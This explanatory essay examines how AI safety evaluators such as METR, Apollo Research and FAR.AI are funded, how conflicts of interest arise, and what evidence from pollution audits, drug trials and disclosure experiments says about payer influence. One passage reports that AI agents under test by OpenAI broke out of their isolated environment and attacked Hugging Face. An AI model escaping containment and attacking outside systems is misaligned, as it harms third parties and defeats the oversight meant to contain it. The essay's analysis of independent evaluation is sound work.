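# Funding disclosure and firewalls in AI safety research organisations

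## How AI safety research is paid for, and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Some of it happens inside AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The rest happens in universities, government bodies and small independent organisations. Many of these independent organisations are evaluators, which test a developer's models or review its safety practices from outside. Evaluators have few natural customers, because the public benefits from their reports but does not buy them, and the companies with a commercial reason to buy them are the ones being assessed. Evaluators therefore rely on donations, foundation grants, government money, paid contracts and free use of the models they test. Much of this support comes directly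 or indirectly from AI developers.

Seven organisations appear repeatedly below. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided and whether their developers might lose control of them. Apollo Research tests models for deception and the hidden pursuit of goals. FAR.AI combines technical safety research with programmes that bring new people into the field. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and runs benchmarks. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how models behave. Goodfire, a company with outside investors, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, put the wider field at a few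 dozen organisations worldwide.

### Legal forms

An organisation's legal form determines who can own it, who signs its contracts and how much of its accounts the public can see. Most evaluators are independent charities. A US charity has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus. Unless it is small, it must also file a public annual return (Form 990) with the IRS, the US tax authority.

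A new project often starts without being a separate legal entity. An established charity, called the fiscal sponsor, receives the project's donations, employs its staff, signs its agreements and reports everything in the charity's own return. This saves months of paperwork but makes it hard for outsiders to separate the project's income from the sponsor's. METR began in a similar position, as a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, and announced in December 2023 that it was leaving to become an independent nonprofit. METR's 2024 return, which appears in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows year-end net assets of $5,404,631, exactly equal to that year's surplus, so the new entity must have started the year with no net assets.

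A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Unlike a charity, it can raise money from investors, and it will normally need paying customers to give them a return. Goodfire is a PBC. Anthropic is one too, so the form is not evidence of independence from the industry.

The last group is government institutes. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the outside testers of its models. Taxpayers fund these institutes, so no developer can cut their budgets, though a minister can. They may also fund other organisations. METR, for example, lists the AI Security Institute among its supporters.

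### Five kinds of support

Within any of these forms, support can come as unrestricted grants, restricted grants, contracts, in-kind support or shares in an AI company. A grant is money given for a purpose without buying a service or owning the results. The recipient may spend an unrestricted grant on anything within its mission, while a restricted grant is tied to a named project or purpose. A contract is payment for an agreed service or product, on terms that the client negotiates. In-kind support consists of free goods, in this field mainly access to models and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. Shares can pay for research when an organisation holds them or when a donor's wealth consists of them. The table gives the usual position for each type of support, though particular agreements can differ.

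| Support | Who sets the work | Who owns the result and may publish it | What makes the support stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | The recipient | The recipient | The giver declines to renew |
| Restricted grant | The giver chooses the purpose, the recipient designs the work | Usually the recipient, sometimes with a duty to publish | The project ends, or the recipient strays from the purpose |
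| Contract | The client, through the specification | Whoever the contract names, often the client | Delivery, expiry or cancellation |
| In-kind support | The recipient, within the access and time that the developer allows | The recipient, subject to the terms of access | The developer closes the account or withholds the next model |
| Shares | The shareholder, or the recipient of the shareholder's gifts | The recipient; the shares carry no claim on the research | The share price falls, or the holder's giving ends |

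A funder that gives an unrestricted grant can influence the recipient only through the decision to renew it, and how much that matters depends on how many other funders the recipient has. Restricting the grant gives the funder more influence over what is studied, but no more influence over what the research finds. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, brought together about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of it was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The funders did not pay for a particular finding, but the money was for evaluations and not for whatever METR might have preferred to study a year later.

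Developers also make restricted grants. Anthropic has offered $5 million, along with model access and technical support, for research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. It promises that grantees will work fully independently and publish their work as open-source projects. Those terms are about as generous as possible on ownership and publication. Anthropic still chose the subject, and presumably chooses among the applicants, so any influence it has comes before the research starts.

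Research done under contract addresses the client's questions first. RAND, a nonprofit with more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, does most of its research for government agencies and other sponsors. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, philanthropy pays for research on questions that are too big, complex or new for its clients. But contracts are not inherently worse than grants. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, which ties it to a regulator rather than to a company it assesses. A grant from a developer would create a closer tie than that contract does.

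In-kind support may be the hardest of the five to do without, though it looks the most innocent because no money changes hands. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model, and the developer also decides how long the evaluator can use it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the model Astra before release, as NPR reported. It received four, and it reduced the scope of its assessment. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. OpenAI had in effect helped set the scope of the work without acting as a client. In-kind support is also hard to see in accounts, since the IRS tells charities to leave donated services out of the contributions they report, and free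 model use probably falls under that rule.

Shares differ from other forms of support because their value can rise or fall without any decision by the developer. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business, owns a stake in it that OpenAI valued at $130 billion in October 2025, according to América TeVé's *Fundación de OpenAI promete otorgan subvenciones por $1.000 millones en un año*. According to the headline, the foundation has promised $1 billion in grants within a year. A charity that received one would have a grant on ordinary terms, but from a funder whose wealth rises and falls with one AI company.

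An indirect tie is a link to a developer through a third party. Shares and pooled industry money can both create such ties. For example, FAR.AI openly thanked the AI Safety Fund as a principal supporter in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The fund is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. It was one of at least five large supporters behind the total of more than $30 million. How much weight a tie of that size deserves is a matter of judgement.

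### Conflicts of interest, and four responses to them

A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a person's or an organisation's judgement, or that people could reasonably think might sway it, whether or not it does. Pointing out a conflict is therefore not an accusation of bias, and an evaluator with a clean record can still have one. Reasonable doubts count because others rely on an evaluator's judgement without being able to repeat the work. If they have good reason to doubt the judgement, it is much less useful even when it is correct.

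Payment is the most obvious tie that can create a conflict of interest, but not the only one. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Expected income counts too, because an evaluator can worry about losing business before it has received any payment. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, on the auditor's worry: "Is my business going to dry up?"

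The word "reasonably" keeps the definition from covering everybody. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she started the organisation, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and such careers are common among people who know how to test these systems. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the UK safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that expertise will probably mean that "their careers have crossed". If every former job were disqualifying, few competent evaluators would remain. But most people would expect an organisation to act if an evaluator currently holds shares in the developer or has a spouse on its payroll.

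An organisation that finds a conflict can respond in four ways. It can refuse the money or other benefit, which removes the tie but loses the income. It can disclose the tie, which leaves it in place and relies on readers to allow for it. It can recuse the person concerned from the decision or assessment that the conflict affects. Or it can set up a firewall, which is a set of rules that stop one part of the organisation, or its funders, from influencing another part or passing information to it.

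Recusal, refusal, firewalls and disclosure suit different conflicts. Recusal works for a tie that belongs to one person, such as a researcher's marriage, but not for free tokens, which benefit the whole organisation. An organisation can refuse cash, but an evaluator that refused all access to unreleased models could not test them. A firewall can keep fundraisers away from the drafting of a report, but people outside the organisation cannot see whether it holds. Disclosure is always possible and takes little effort, which may be why organisations so often use it alone. METR's stated policy combines these responses by committing it to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain in its reports.

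In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic pays for their work, and Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. Accenture could respond to this potential conflict of interest with refusal, disclosure, recusal or a firewall. Refusal would mean giving up one of the two engagements. Disclosure would mean naming the sales relationship wherever the evaluators report. Recusal would mean keeping anyone who earns from the sales side off the evaluation, and a firewall would mean separating the two teams' managers, budgets and files. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict, so their readers cannot tell whether Accenture had taken any of these steps.

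### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

Until that summer, outside evaluation was a specialist concern. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, and METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access who check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow. They would also report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.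 Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories undertake to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, in addition to having internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls and a board committee. The accord does not specify what would make an auditor or evaluator independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing either. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports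 that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing.

METR's tax return for 2024 reported contributions of $13,603,035, out of total revenue of $13,639,155, and no income from selling services. On 14 August 2026, in a post listed among its *Updates*, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is more than five times the 2024 contributions, but it is METR's own total of what donors have promised, which may be spread over several years, while the 2024 figure is what METR reported to the IRS as contributions for a single year. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to an annual rate of $142 million, which assumes that METR would raise the same amount in another six months.

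The same Protos article reports an accusation by Kevin Bass, a Substack author, that part of METR's support can be traced to a donor's Anthropic shares. Protos says it did not evaluate the claim. The accusation drew nearly five million views within days of Amodei's essay and started a public argument about indirect ties, which had been treated as a technicality.

By October the pledges had led to two opposite ways of funding the same kind of work. Anthropic was funding Accenture directly, citing the importance and urgency of the task. It had also given six METR researchers employee-level access, with company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but METR's policy is to take no company money. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors. Anthropic conceded that there was no settled system for funding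 independent evaluation and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. For now, embedded evaluators must rely largely on money from the developer or from philanthropists, some of whom hold shares in the developers.

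## Evidence that the payer affects the findings

Safeguards against conflicts of interest are worthwhile only if who pays assessors affects what they report. Researchers have tested whether it does using factory auditors, drug trials and students guessing the value of coins in a jar. None of these settings closely resembles AI evaluation, so each study's methods matter as much as its result.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

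Proposals for AI auditing often start with the case of Enron, a US energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after revealing that its public accounts had overstated profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had neither corrected nor exposed the errors, and had also sold Enron consulting services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client, and conclude that financial dependence undermines oversight.

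The case shows that a large auditor with a reputation to lose can fail badly while it depends on its client for income. It cannot show that the dependence caused the failure, or how often such dependence causes failures. Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, lists a dozen other corporate scandals from the same period, including WorldCom and Xerox, in which the auditors had conflicts. But companies nearly always pay their own auditors, so the auditors of companies that had no scandal had conflicts too. Testing whether the dependence causes failures therefore requires a comparison with auditors who work on different terms.

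A conflict of interest may bias advice even when the person giving it is sincere. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 stock analysts who followed the company still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy", and many of them worked for banks that wanted its business. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, point out that many of these analysts may have believed their own advice.

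### A field experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) makes the comparison that the Enron case lacks. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to both the plant and the regulator.

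The scheme's rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for false readings. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

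The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the terms of their audits in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant paid nothing.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
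- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of plants in both groups so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution.

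Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, the fine solids in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found 59% of plants over it. The auditors placed 73% of readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new terms lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particulate readings under the new terms still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

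Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new terms. This is strong evidence that the terms of the work changed the findings, and it shows that better auditors in the reformed group do not explain the difference. A stricter version of the test compares each firm's pollution readings with the re-checks. Its result is in the same direction but is based on far fewer readings and is not statistically significant.

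Plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which seldom took its harshest measures against plants slightly over the limit but threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports apparently led plants to pollute less only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

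The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported readings in the reformed group did jump at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant that can still choose its auditor can look for a lenient one, even if the fee comes from somewhere else. The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a pool funded by the audited industry, which is what Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI.

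Gujarat's regulator has since adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie, which funded the study, dates the revised scheme to January 2015. This was a policy decision based on one experiment, not a replication. The closest evidence to independent support comes from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

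### Company money in medical research

Medicine has far more data on funding and findings, though the data are weaker evidence of cause. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane systematic review last updated in 2017, covers 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second. Only four papers had usable data on harmful side effects, and their pooled estimate is too imprecise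 to show a difference.

Cochrane found no difference between the sponsored studies and other studies in how they allocated patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies (0.70 to 0.98, from six papers). A reader who checked only the methods would have missed this problem. The bias may instead enter through the choice of question, the comparison treatment or the wording of the conclusion.

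Cochrane concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but this kind of evidence cannot fully support that causal claim. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and companies may pay for trials of products they already have good reason to expect will work. That could explain some of the favourable results, but not why the conclusions match the results less well in sponsored trials.

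### What disclosure does to advice

After the accounting scandals, US regulation separated auditing from consulting at accounting firms. Even so, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure works only if readers discount conflicted advice by about the right amount and advisers do not change their advice in response to disclosing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both conditions on 147 students in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

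Some students acted as advisers and examined six jars of coins closely. The others, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the jar's value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers in one group also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while advisers in the other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed higher. A note in large bold type told estimators about this conflict in only one of those two groups. The jars held $18.16 on average.

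| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

The first two columns show that the conflict alone inflated the advice. Disclosure then more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew of the conflict moved further from the advice than those who did not, but the extra adjustment was less than $2.50 and the advice had risen by $4, so their errors were larger. The differences in earnings between the two conflicted groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

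Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers who expect the audience to discount their advice inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less bound to be fair once the audience has been warned. Estimators may have trouble ignoring a number once they have seen it. In another experiment described in the dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing suggested answers that were far too high or far too low. Telling them that the source wanted to push their answers up or down did not significantly change how far the suggestions swayed them.

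The coin-jar experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth and discounting it could make a guess worse. The same team therefore ran a second version with 261 people and four houses near the university, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each adviser kept the same estimator for all four rounds. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand $255,000. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, but still too little.

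Other experiments found that disclosure can reduce bias. Koch and Schmidt found this when estimators received feedback and advisers could build a reputation, Church and Kuang when estimators could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers worked under a strong professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value to within a narrow range, so any suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. Real advisers can usually claim an honest mistake. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he is not a neutral judge, but Church and Kuang acknowledge the limitation in their own study. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again, with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse,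 and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Disclosure seems to help when the audience can find out whether the advice was bad and penalise the adviser for it, and it can backfire when the adviser can plausibly deny it. The experiments give no reason to hide a conflict, since they also show that people who do not know about one follow inflated advice. But they do give a reason not to treat disclosure as a substitute for removing the conflict. The advisers in these two experiments also could not give up the conflict, whereas an organisation that must publish its ties can decide not to have them.

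### How much carries over to AI evaluators

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. Either way, the developer controls the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Both papers have several authors who work for organisations that assess AI or promote its assessment, and who therefore have an interest in the subject. The papers' observations also concern incentives and do not measure bias. Measuring it would require comparing findings on the same model from evaluators with different ties to its developer but the same access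 and time.

AI developers choose their assessors much as the plants in Gujarat did. Assessors also depend on repeat clients in both settings, and this problem may be worse in AI. A pollution auditor that lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, whereas an evaluator of the most capable models has only a handful of potential clients. Findings are also harder to check in AI. An engineering college could return to a factory ten days later and measure the same chimney, but nobody can repeat a test on an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

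The size of the Gujarat effect probably does not carry over to AI safety evaluation. Fees in Gujarat were too low to pay for proper measurements, and auditors seem to have invented many of their readings. An evaluator that runs its tests and publishes the details has much less opportunity to invent results. It still has to choose what to test and how to word its conclusions, and company money may affect both of these choices in drug research.

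The drug-trial figures concern sponsorship, so they have little direct bearing on evaluators such as METR that take no payment from developers. But a developer can still withdraw an unpaid evaluator's access to its models. The Gujarat reform stopped plants from choosing their auditors as well as from paying them, so the experiment cannot show whether ending the payments alone would have been enough.

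Many people who work for evaluators chose the job because they worry about AI risk, and they may resist pressure to soften a report better than an underpaid pollution auditor would. But good intentions offer limited protection. Cain and Banker argue that most biased physicians mean well, and that objectivity is hardest where the right answer is unclear. It is much harder to say clearly whether a model is hiding its aims than how much soot a factory emits. Concern about AI risk could also bias findings in the opposite direction, if donors who fear AI are more willing to renew a grant after alarming results. The factories and drug companies in these studies wanted favourable findings, so the studies don't show how strong that effect might be.

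## Deciding which money to accept

An evaluator can decide in advance what money it will accept from AI developers, or it can judge each offer as it comes. Judging each offer is risky because the people deciding will want the money and can usually find a reason why this particular offer is harmless. Several organisations have therefore published standing rules. METR and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research group, refuse developers' money. FAR.AI limits it to a tenth of its revenue. Apollo Research asks developers to pay for its evaluations, subject to conditions. These are the organisations' own statements of their rules and don't establish whether they follow them.

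### Refusal

METR relies on donations and states that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". Its *Why donate?* also rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity. The charity is legally the giver, but the account holder picks the recipient.

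METR states a prohibition about employees, but for companies it describes only what it has done so far. METR's *Featured Research* is firmer about risk assessments, stating that METR does not accept compensation for them.

The ban on employees' donations replaced a much looser rule. In a fundraising post for METR on the Effective Altruism Forum, Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, METR could have accepted almost $6.8 million of its $13.6 million in 2024 contributions from such employees. METR could truthfully say under either rule that it took no money from AI companies, so readers can infer little from that claim alone about how much money comes from the companies' employees. The present ban still does not cover former employees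 of developers who kept their shares.

METR recommends giving through every.org, which passes donations on in unrestricted batches. METR does not explain on its donation page how it finds out where the donors in a batch work.

The rule in IAPS's *Governance* is wider in one respect, because it bars money from all for-profit organisations, whether or not they develop AI. IAPS also refuses "funding that we believe might compromise our intellectual independence". All its money comes from nonprofit philanthropies and individual donors. But IAPS does not expressly exclude individuals who work for developers. Because the for-profit rule depends on legal form, it would also allow a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with an enormous stake in OpenAI. Only the independence clause could block that grant. Such a clause can cover unforeseen cases, but outsiders cannot predict what it will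 exclude, because it depends on what IAPS's leaders believe.

### What refusal buys and what it costs

If an evaluator refuses a developer's money, the developer cannot threaten to cut its fee. The evaluator is also free to choose its work, whereas a contractor has to deliver what the client ordered. Barnes told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that METR can ask what matters most for the field and do something else if a particular evaluation of a particular model is not that important.

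One objection to free evaluation is that it subsidises companies that could easily afford to pay. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI says it charges developers "to avoid subsidizing private actors". Barnes herself called the sums "pocket change" for the developers.

Whether an evaluator's free work subsidises a developer depends on what would have happened without it. If the developer would have paid for the same assessment, donors have saved it the fee, and the evaluator has less to spend on work that no company would buy. If the evaluator publishes findings that the developer would never have paid for, donors have funded a public benefit. METR's published assessments mostly look like the second case. Its advice to developers on their safety policies is closer to a subsidy, although the public may benefit from that too.

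The other objection concerns hiring. Barnes explains in her post that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR needs researchers who could otherwise work for the developers. METR has to compete with these companies on pay, and she wrote that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree.

That is a real drawback, but fees from developers probably would not remove it. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that METR roughly matches AI companies' cash salaries but cannot match the shares they offer. She guessed that competing with those shares might take ten times METR's pay. She also said that METR's growth had been limited by difficulty finding technical staff, not by difficulty raising money. Later evidence is mixed. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR credited donors' support and strong interest from candidates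 for a run of good hires, including an experienced chief operating officer. Yet in September, after METR had announced $71 million in new commitments, Business Standard reported Barnes as saying that it still struggled to hire enough researchers.

For an organisation with METR's donors, then, refusing fees probably prevents few hires. A new evaluator without such donors may be unable to hire anyone without contract income. In the same interview, Barnes also said that METR could charge more for its services if money became the bottleneck.

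### Payment with conditions

Apollo Research starts from the view that evaluators deserve fair pay and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, at least until better mechanisms exist. Its published conditions are:

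- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from the evaluation of that organisation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The ban on outcome-dependent pay stops developers from paying a bonus for a clean report. Without the ban on grants and investments, a developer could still pay an ordinary fee for a favourable evaluation and make a generous grant a few months later, and nobody could tell whether the grant was a reward. The ban on investments has mattered more since January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can have shareholders.

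Requiring the fee to be at fair market value should rule out the same kind of reward inside the fee itself. This condition is hard to apply because frontier evaluations have few buyers and sellers, so there is hardly a market price to compare with. An evaluator could make it easier to check by charging every client, including governments, from one list of daily rates.

Even under these conditions, the developer chooses the evaluator, and the evaluator hopes for another contract. Apollo says it has published some details of its policy, but these do not include a limit on the share of income from any one developer. An evaluator could meet all four conditions while earning 60% of its income from a single developer.

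OpenAI's position fits Apollo's rule well. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline. The compensation is direct payment, subsidised use of its models (for instance through API credits, which are prepaid use of a model through its programming interface), or both. OpenAI says it never makes payment contingent on results, but that promise does not cover whether it hires the same assessor again.

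Outsiders cannot easily verify OpenAI's promise about payment. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with assessors, but they cover publication and confidentiality and leave out the payment terms. One excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor bound by that clause could not publish its fee without permission, even to confirm that OpenAI had kept its promise.

The best argument for accepting payment may be that donations cannot support as much evaluation as people now want. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". Barnes has described METR as an organisation that prototypes oversight rather than auditing every company, and she expected others to offer the more formal service. Under that division of labour, refusing payment would suit the organisation that invents and criticises methods, while accepting it would suit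 those that routinely apply the methods to many models. The routine evaluators would then need stronger protection against losing a client, because they would have more clients.

### A cap on developer revenue

FAR.AI accepts payment from for-profit developers but limits the amount. It charges them market rates where practical, and it may work free of charge for governments, standards bodies and like-minded nonprofits. Its leaders must approve every engagement. Revenue from for-profit developers, or from "charitable entities acting on behalf of for-profit developers", may not exceed 10% of FAR.AI's total annual revenue. FAR.AI gives independence as the reason for the cap but does not explain why it chose 10%. Presumably an organisation that can survive losing a tenth of its income can risk displeasing a client.

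The total includes the developers' money. If D is revenue from developers and O is all other revenue, the rule is D ≤ 0.10 × (D + O), which simplifies to D ≤ O / 9. An organisation with $9 million of other revenue may therefore take at most $1 million from developers.

Suppose it takes the full $1 million, and a $2 million grant then lapses. Total revenue falls from $10 million to $8 million, and the developers' share rises to 12.5%. The organisation has breached its cap without signing a new contract. To comply again, it must find $2 million elsewhere or give up about $222,000 of its developer revenue. The cap thus requires an organisation to turn away paying clients just when it is short of money, which is when its leaders will be most tempted to make an exception. FAR.AI's published policy includes no procedure for a breach.

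An internal limit of 8%, below the public limit of 10%, would help. An organisation that kept developer revenue to about $778,000 from the start, just under 8% of its total, could lose that $2 million grant and still be within its public limit.

Annual revenue is also an awkward base for a cap because grants arrive unevenly. US accounting rules generally require a charity to record an unconditional multi-year pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it. An organisation that recorded $30 million of pledges from other donors in one year could take $3.3 million from developers that year. If it raised only $6 million from other donors the next year, its limit would drop to about $667,000, even if its spending stayed the same. A three-year average would give a steadier limit.

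The phrase about charities acting for developers closes an obvious loophole, but FAR.AI does not define it. The AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's own principal supporters, is a difficult case because an industry body backs it. Barnes favours pooled funds like this, which each developer pays into, because an evaluator's income then does not depend on whether a particular developer liked its report. By that reasoning, the fund's grants need not count towards the cap. But a fund that distributes the industry's money could reasonably be said to act on the industry's behalf, in which case its grants should count. When 80,000 Hours interviewed her, Barnes put the fund at about $10 million, which could not have supported many evaluators for long.

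### Free tokens and access as a form of dependence

OpenAI lists API credits among the ways it compensates assessors. METR states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but discloses that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Because OpenAI counts such credits as compensation and METR does not, anyone comparing two evaluators' policies needs to check what each means by the word.

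A theft at METR gives some idea of the sums involved. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key from a researcher's cloud server in March and spent three weeks running publicly available models on METR's account. They used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free, equal to more than 4% of METR's contributions in 2024. METR said it missed the theft partly because it was used to running large volumes of tokens, and partly because it wasn't paying for them and so had no natural ceiling on spending. The $600,000 covers only the attackers' use, and METR describes its own use only as significant.

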